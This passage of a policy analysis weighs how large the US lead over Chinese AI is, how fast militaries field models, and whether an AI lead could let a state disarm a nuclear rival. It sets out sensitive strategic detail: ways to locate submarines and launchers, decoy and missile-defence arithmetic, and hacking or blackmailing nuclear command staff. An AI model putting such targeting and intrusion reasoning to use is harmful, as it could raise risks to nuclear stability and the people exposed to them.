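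Government testers then tried Kimi K3 on hacking, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Both results can be right, because a person comparing two good answers to an everyday question may notice little difference between models that perform very differently at breaking into a web browser. The hacking result is more relevant for military purposes.

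The gap between released and unreleased models is the hardest to estimate. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it hasn't made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. American companies hold models back too. If an American company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company tests its own for one, a four-month American lead in releases means a six-month lead in finished models.

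### What a few months are worth

The best open models scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap in ability equals about seven months of progress, which is longer than Epoch AI's four-month lag.

The figures differ because progress comes in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until November, when a new one scores 154. An open model that scores 151 in March is four months behind, because no closed model reached 151 before November. But it is only one point better than the best closed model of October, and by March the best closed model may score 158. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a real example from a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model only 3.4 months older, when the best closed model already scored 60.

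At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a one-day lead equals about 0.04 points. The index couldn't detect a lead that small, because its range of uncertainty for GPT-5.5 is about ten points wide.

A lag of a few months matters more in hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead, 2.8 times as long.

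Whether that is enough to matter depends on what lies between the two levels. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, contrasts gradual gains with abrupt ones. In one of its examples, a small difference in planning ability would have a large effect. A supply route looks attractive until the twelfth decision, when it turns out to be a trap. A planner that can look only ten decisions ahead will walk into it, while one that can look twelve ahead will avoid it and may set such traps for others.

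This is the best argument for taking a lead of months seriously. But it works only if a threshold lies between the two sides' abilities, and no published test shows one that would decide a war.

### How a lead shrinks

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine states have built nuclear weapons, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them. AI researchers publish many of their most important methods, and the chips are commercial products. The main preprint server received about 12,500 AI papers in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. Dotterrer also reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year.

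Published methods probably don't explain all of the catching up. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, and the model scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. It came out less than six months after GPT-5. If the computing power needed for a given score falls to a third each year, an elevenfold saving should take more than two years. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Moonshot may simply have been more efficient. But the gap between the expected and actual times is large enough to suggest that followers have other ways to catch up.

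One of these is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) calls it a major reason for the shrinking American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants the government to restrict them, so its accusation needs independent support, though OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints.

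Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much worse on the hardest hacking tasks. If so, distillation helps lagging developers catch up faster in general chatbot abilities than in abilities that can be used as weapons.

Stealing a finished model would close the gap at once, at least until the owner released a better one. Researchers who move abroad can also take knowledge with them, but China depends on this less than it did. Dotterrer cites figures showing that the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Researchers also moved between countries less often. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited with DeepSeek's R1 model had studied at Chinese universities,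 and almost half had never studied anywhere else.

### What could widen it

Computing power is the clearest American advantage. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China had 15 per cent. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

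Dotterrer is less confident. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters then relied mainly on chips of that generation. China also has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in other countries. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but by May the Senate hadn't passed it.

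Secrecy could also widen the lead. If a developer stops publishing its methods and keeps its best model for internal use, rivals can't read the methods or distil the model. But Christiano objects that a secretive project earns less money.

The largest effect could come from AI that does AI research, which is the basis of the intelligence-explosion argument. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to lead to an advantage in methods, because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and AI systems will increasingly run those experiments themselves. It also reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. But fixes for known kinds of bugs are easier to check than new ways to train a model, so the speed-up may not carry over to AI research.

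The AI frontier has risen in a roughly straight line on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. It should be rising faster and faster if AI research had begun to accelerate itself, so this is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scale of the index is partly a matter of choice. AISI's cyber measurements, by contrast, suggest acceleration. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and three months later it cut that estimate to 4.7 months.

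If the leaders' own AI were speeding up their research much more than anyone else's, followers should be falling further behind. Epoch AI put open models about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, while AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed over a similar period. These changes are small and inconsistent, and don't suggest that the leaders are pulling away. Pruet and colleagues, whose employer has good reason to promote AI's effect on science, say there are still very few measurements of that effect and no sound way to project it.

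### From a model to a weapon in use

Estimates of how long it takes to field AI are much vaguer than estimates of the lead. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but it doesn't say how many years. Anthropic claims that a state could field a new ability in hacking, targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years", but gives no example of an armed force that has done this with a swarm.

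Most of the reasons for delay have little to do with the model. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists the usual ways military AI projects fail. The data may be poor or missing when the system needs it. The model may never leave the laboratory, or it may not work with existing equipment. Its users may get too little training. In armed forces, separate organisations often build the computers, the model and the final system, so each handover can cause another delay.

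A useful technique can exist for decades before it becomes important in a war. For example, Ukrainian drones can lock onto an image of the target and steer themselves for the last part of the flight, when jamming would cut the pilot's connection. Expensive weapons have used the same idea since the 1970s, but it became important in Ukraine when companies put it into software for cheap, mass-produced drones.

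The timing test showed that a state can invent a system first but field it second if its fielding is slow. For example, if one state invents a system three months before its rival but takes 36 months to field it, and the rival takes 24, the rival has the weapon in month 27, nine months before the first state. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Lead in invention | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Who has the weapon first |
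|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36 months | 24 months | The rival, by 9 months |
| 3 months | 24 months | 24 months | The leader, by 3 months |
| 12 months | 36 months | 24 months | Neither |
| 24 months | 36 months | 24 months | The leader, by 12 months |

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Slow fielding would waste half of even a 24-month lead.

A force that is slow to adopt new models also risks going to war with an old one. If the frontier advances 14 index points a year, a force using a year-old American model is 14 points behind, while a rival that installs the newest open model is about 8 points behind. The rival would have the better AI even though its country had never led.

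Grossman and Goldman go further and argue that an army doesn't need the most advanced model, and that a good enough model that fits well into a working system can be more useful. They point out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same software flaws as Mythos. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, also thinks that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a force that can't absorb AI to someone with a feast in front of him and his jaw wired shut.

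### Official attempts to field AI faster

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. According to the Modern War Institute, it requires the armed forces to integrate commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release and gives a new board the job of removing barriers. If they met this target, the delay between release and integration would be much shorter than the measured US lead over Chinese models.

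Fielding a weapon takes more than integrating a model, though. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget didn't reflect the strategy, and that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or sensors. An army project to make AI work without reliable communications began in March 2026 and is still at an early stage. The army also created a career track for AI officers in December 2025, but graduates of its AI training programme have had worse promotion prospects than other officers, which encourages them to leave.

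China relies mainly on what it calls military-civil fusion, policies meant to move civilian technology into the armed forces quickly. An American intelligence assessment of March 2026 describes a co-ordinated national effort to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Anthropic says the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to co-ordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. These accounts come from American sources, some of which want a stronger American response. They show that China is buying AI for its forces but don't establish how many units can use it well.

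Some software mostly avoids the delay. Hacking tools, intelligence analysis and planning aids run on existing computers, and the staff who use them already do similar work. A new steering program for drones can also spread quickly if the drones have suitable cameras and processors, but a new submarine, missile or robot can't. Even software needs approval for use, secure computers and the right data, so a delay of weeks is plausible for a hacking team that already uses AI but much less plausible for a whole army.

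### Trying to preserve the lead

Elbaum proposes to give the US military a head start on each new model. Pentagon staff would work inside the AI companies, and when they saw an important new ability, the company would delay the public release. If the military had a model to itself for 60 days and needed 30 to integrate it, the military would be using the model a month before rivals could begin to distil it. But the company would lose sales during the delay, and ordinary users would be without a tool that could help them repair their systems.

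That plan depends on the government and the companies having good relations, but their relations have been poor. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on classified American networks, and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

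An order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two latest models, which led the company to disable both for everyone. The order applied to people and not just to countries, and a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses an account. The NSA was using Mythos again by August, so it lost access for less than three months.

A three-month shutdown equals most of the four-month gap between closed and open models. During it, Chinese developers can't distil the disabled models, but they can keep developing their own and learn from other American models that are still on sale. American users who relied on the disabled models have to wait.

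## Technical assessments: whether an AI leader could disarm a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether an AI lead can be decisive. A leader hasn't dominated a rival that can still destroy several of its cities, however poor the rival's AI is. States protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, called a second-strike capability, in different ways. The United States divides its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can move and hide, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

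In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. Better AI could make the leader much stronger in conventional fighting. To avoid a contest over nuclear risk, though, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, stop the order to use them or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

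Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed these possibilities in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. They think AI could help with all of them, but that being nearly certain of success would remain extremely difficult. Govind Pimpale makes the best opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leader could then afford huge networks of sensors and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices.

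The worry that a state could disarm a nuclear rival predates modern AI. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later.

### Why nearly complete success is not enough

Suppose an attacker has to destroy all ten of a rival's missile submarines or launchers. If each attack has a 95 per cent chance of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The table gives the chance of complete success for larger forces and better weapons.

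| Targets | Each attack succeeds 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% | Success rate per attack needed for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99.95% |

An attacker can improve its odds by firing twice at every target. If the two shots are independent, each of the ten targets has only a 1 in 400 chance of surviving, and the chance of destroying all ten rises to 97.5 per cent. Extra shots make up for unreliable missiles, but they do little about bad information, because a second missile aimed at the wrong place misses for the same reason as the first.

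The 60 per cent figure would change if the attacks' failures were linked. If all the failures came from one flaw in the targeting software, the ten attacks would succeed or fail together. The chance of complete success would rise to 95 per cent, but in the other 5 per cent of cases the rival's whole force would survive. If failure in one attack instead tended to coincide with success in the others, perhaps because moving sensors to one patrol area left another uncovered, the chance of complete success could fall as low as 50 per cent.

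A shared flaw that the planners don't know about is more dangerous for them. Suppose their weapons work 99.5 per cent of the time in trials, so they expect a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten targets. If there is also a one in ten chance that the rival's new decoys fool the entire system, the real chance of success is about 86 per cent, and more reliable missiles could not raise it above 90 per cent.

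*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain from a disarming strike to make it worthwhile:

minimum gain = [cost of attacking + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation] / π

Here π is the chance of complete success. If the attacker would lose 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if its rival retaliated, a 60 per cent chance of success would justify an attack only if success brought a gain of about 68 units. At a 95 per cent chance, a gain of about 6 would be enough. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation provides no such safeguard in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate its rival in every domain. This assumes that the winner could disarm its rival, which is the question at issue. A rival with working submarines could still retaliate against a state with AGI.

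Nuclear strategists disagree about whether it is worth being able to destroy only part of a rival's arsenal. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. The US government has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that thinks this way might take a greater risk in a crisis if AI reduced its expected losses, though it would still have to accept losing two cities.

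### Finding submarines

Pimpale proposes using satellites to find submarines. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface. A satellite can detect this wake with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. Other satellites could send laser pulses into the sea and, in clear weather, detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Since both methods give only occasional sightings, underwater drones would follow each submarine after it is found. AI would combine the satellite data with data from sonar and other sensors, and steer the drones.

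Submarines are very hard to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound, and a modern submarine is quieter than the ocean around it. Winter-Levy points out that submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and know where every submarine is at the same moment.

A sighting also goes out of date quickly. After an hour, a submarine moving at five knots (about nine kilometres an hour) could be anywhere in an area of roughly 270 square kilometres. After a day, the area is about 155,000 square kilometres, larger than Greece. The plan therefore needs drones as well as satellites, but most underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position.

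Building such a network would take years. Pimpale says the United States will launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. The plan also needs the laser satellites and a very large fleet of drones. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. A navy could practise following a few submarines in peacetime but couldn't rehearse sinking all of them within minutes.

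The defender's countermeasures are much cheaper. The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where hostile drones are easier to find. Fearon relays a suggestion that the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow.

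An attacker would have some historical precedent for tracking a rival's submarines. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but even then the United States could not have sunk every submarine, and a single missed one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

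### Finding mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because the task is largely to find a known object in many pictures. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can examine. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs to train a program on.

AI wouldn't need to find a launcher's exact position. In most published models, the attacker covers the area where the launcher might be with nuclear explosions. Suppose a launcher is somewhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, and one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. The attacker needs at least 45 warheads for this one launcher. If AI narrows the search to a radius of five kilometres, six warheads are enough.

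Crews can make mobile launchers much harder to find by moving them in short bursts at night and waiting under bridges or in tunnels. Radar satellites can image the ground through darkness and cloud, and a large constellation would leave fewer gaps in coverage when launchers could move unobserved, but the satellites can't detect launchers inside tunnels.

Decoys may be the best cheap countermeasure. Suppose ten real launchers are hidden among 30 decoys that look identical from above, and the attacker has enough warheads for only 20 of the 40 locations. Even if every warhead works, the chance of destroying all ten launchers by picking 20 locations at random is about 1 in 4,600. The attacker needs either twice as many warheads or a program that can recognise the decoys. Lalwani also mentions netting over roads, which Ukraine has used against drones, and in a crisis the defender could attack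 the satellites.

New software could be ready much sooner than a new fleet of satellites, because it would work on pictures that intelligence agencies already have. Testing it is harder, because analysts can hide their own trucks and see whether the program finds them, but they don't know which of the rival's launchers it has missed. The rival can also use AI to design better decoys and plan more confusing movements.

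### Missile defence

A working missile shield would let an attacker miss a few of its rival's weapons. Suppose a first strike destroys all but 15 of the rival's missiles, each with one warhead. If the shield stops each warhead 90 per cent of the time, the chance that none gets through is about 21 per cent. If it stops each one 98 per cent of the time, that chance rises to about 74 per cent. A shield therefore helps most after a very successful first strike.

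Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit an intercontinental missile flying at about 20 times the speed of sound. In space, a light decoy can follow the same path as a real warhead. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this economic disadvantage. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence is unaffordable. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it makes sense to build more interceptors. He proposes putting tens of thousands of them in orbit, an idea the United States once dropped because of the cost.

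The hundredfold fall in price in that example is far more than the tenfold saving Pimpale forecasts. He bases his forecast partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend about half to 70 per cent of their budgets on research, development and administration. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of manufacturing and materials. Pimpale argues that much of that cost is hidden intellectual work too. For example, a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 when its parts may cost only a few thousand.

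Cheap decoys could reverse the advantage again. If the rival adds 20 decoys at $10,000 each to its $1 million missile, it spends $1.2 million. A defender that can't tell the decoys from the warhead needs 21 interceptors, which cost $2.1 million even at the lower price. The economic argument for a shield therefore depends on whether AI can recognise the warhead. A rival can make that harder by flying misleading decoys in its missile tests, so that the defender trains its software on the wrong examples.

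A shield also takes years to build, in plain view. If one rocket carried 50 interceptors, launching 20,000 would take 400 rockets, or more than a year at one launch a day. The rival could use that time to develop weapons that avoid the shield. Russia is already working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon adds that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025. He doubts that a defender could be sure of finding them all.

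### Disrupting command and communications

Hacking needs the least new hardware. An attacker might blind a rival's early-warning system or block the order to launch, leaving the weapons intact but unused. Pimpale doubts that AI could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI might confuse or delay the people who rely on the system.

The American network for controlling nuclear weapons has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and ground stations. Some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground, and many links use different frequencies and software. Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping, and printed tables of random codes for messages that must go by radio. He also stresses that any disruption to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival restored contact.

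Two developments raise doubts about the defenders' case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes American plans to connect nuclear command with a wider network that shares data across the armed forces. The added connections could give an attacker more ways in. Anthropic's Mythos also found flaws in classified American networks in 2026, after the interview with Lalwani and Winter-Levy. Those networks weren't necessarily part of the nuclear system, but the flaws are a reason not to assume that classified networks are secure.

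Attackers could also gain access to nuclear systems through staff. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) warns that AI could help attackers target those responsible for nuclear security. An air gap offers little protection if attackers deceive or blackmail an officer.

Even with access to the rival's networks, an attacker couldn't test its software on the real system without risking discovery, and the rival might interpret an intrusion as the start of a nuclear war. The attacker could test on a replica instead, but the replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret network.

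Cutting a government off from its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to launch a response automatically if an attack appeared to have killed the leadership. Arrangements like these cost little compared with a new submarine, and they mean that cutting communications could itself trigger retaliation.

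### What a lead of days would add

A lead of days in AI adds almost nothing for sensors, drones and interceptors. Even if a factory could make an underwater drone overnight, the drone would take about three weeks to travel 2,500 nautical miles at five knots. Pimpale's argument assumes a much longer lead, with the leader staying far enough ahead to finish several enormous projects while its rival can't afford to respond.

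Hacking depends least on production, and software that analyses existing intelligence comes next. Winter-Levy points out that a rival might never notice such software, because nothing changes outside a data centre. A short lead could matter most if a state had already spent years building satellites and accurate missiles and lacked only the software to combine the data. Within days, one new model might then locate the rival's launchers while another disrupted its communications, though most of the advantage would come from the years of building.

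The leader would still have to trust the result. To be 95 per cent confident that an attack works at least 99.5 per cent of the time, it would need about 600 realistic trials without a single failure. It could not run that many realistic attacks on hidden submarines in a few days. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on that claim, the president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of warheads without anyone being able to fully check it.

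Pimpale thinks a state able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even if it never attacked. But a convincing threat would reveal the secret advantage behind it. If a rival learned that the leader had found its launchers, for example, it would move them.

Submarines already at sea and letters already in safes protect a state from a breakthrough tomorrow, but other countermeasures take time. Netting and decoys take weeks or months to put in place, and a new submarine takes years. Winter-Levy therefore compares how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes before the state has adapted, the state may be vulnerable for a while. A small force that relied on a few trucks would be in much greater danger than one with several submarines always on patrol.

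Nobody can rule out a method that human experts haven't imagined. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a submarine's route by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the route. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally impossible, a claim Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make.

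### A disagreement about capability and belief

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND jointly commissioned the 2025 papers by Kreps and colleagues. Fearon, who gives the firmest answer in them, thinks AGI is unlikely to make a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible against a state that protects its forces well. He accepts that AGI might make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, but expects the threatened state to respond.

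Miles Brundage is more alarmed, though he doesn't set out a technical method for disarming a rival. He worries that a government might believe its opponent was about to neutralise its deterrent and feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information. Cold War governments had many years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the situation within weeks or months.

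Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how capable the other's AI is. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because states would reach a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. Karl Mueller expects armed forces to need more than a few years to absorb AGI.

Fearon and Brundage can both be right, because leaders may act on a fear that has no technical basis. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. His argument is stronger on what a well-prepared state could do to protect itself than on whether every nuclear power will prepare in time, which depends on budgets and politics as well as physics.

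### How fear could make arsenals more dangerous

A government that fears for its nuclear weapons can protect them in several ways, most of which are risky even if the rival's new capability turns out not to exist.

The quickest way for a state to make a disarming strike harder is to disperse its forces, by sending submarines to sea and moving launchers out of their bases. Dispersal also puts more nuclear weapons on public roads, and launchers that drive faster to avoid detection are more likely to have accidents. A rival that sees the launchers leave may think they are preparing to fire.

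The state can also launch sooner. Under a policy called launch on warning, it fires when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. If the missiles come from another continent, leaders have less than half an hour to decide. Pimpale notes that missiles on low, fast paths from nearby submarines could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

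The obvious danger of a faster launch procedure is launching on a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a mistake. Invented figures can illustrate how a faster procedure could become more dangerous than the attack it guards against. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year, and careful checks leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each time. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 2 per cent. If shorter deadlines raise the risk to 1 in 100 each time, that chance rises to about 18 per cent. AI might also improve warning systems, as NTI points out, and so reduce false alarms.

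Fear of hacking could lead a government to let lower-ranking commanders launch without further orders. This would make an attack on the capital less useful, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with Dead Hand as a precedent. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that no government is likely to hand the decision to a machine.

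In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that such promises are necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on what human control means. For example, a president with five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is still formally in control.

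Building a larger arsenal takes longer. In the earlier example, doubling the force from ten launchers to 20 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 60 to 36 per cent. But a state that adds launchers may lead its rival to see them as a threat to its own weapons and build more too. Pimpale warns that a state without advanced AI could lose this competition if it spent more on each new silo than the leader spent on defeating that silo. The losing state might then try to sabotage the leader's AI projects while it still could.

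Some precautions carry less of this risk. Lalwani and Winter-Levy recommend searching nuclear networks for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keeping lines of communication open and speaking carefully in public about wonder weapons. A state that repairs its own communications makes itself harder to disarm, and it can do this without threatening anyone else's missiles. Its leaders also have less reason to launch before checking a warning.
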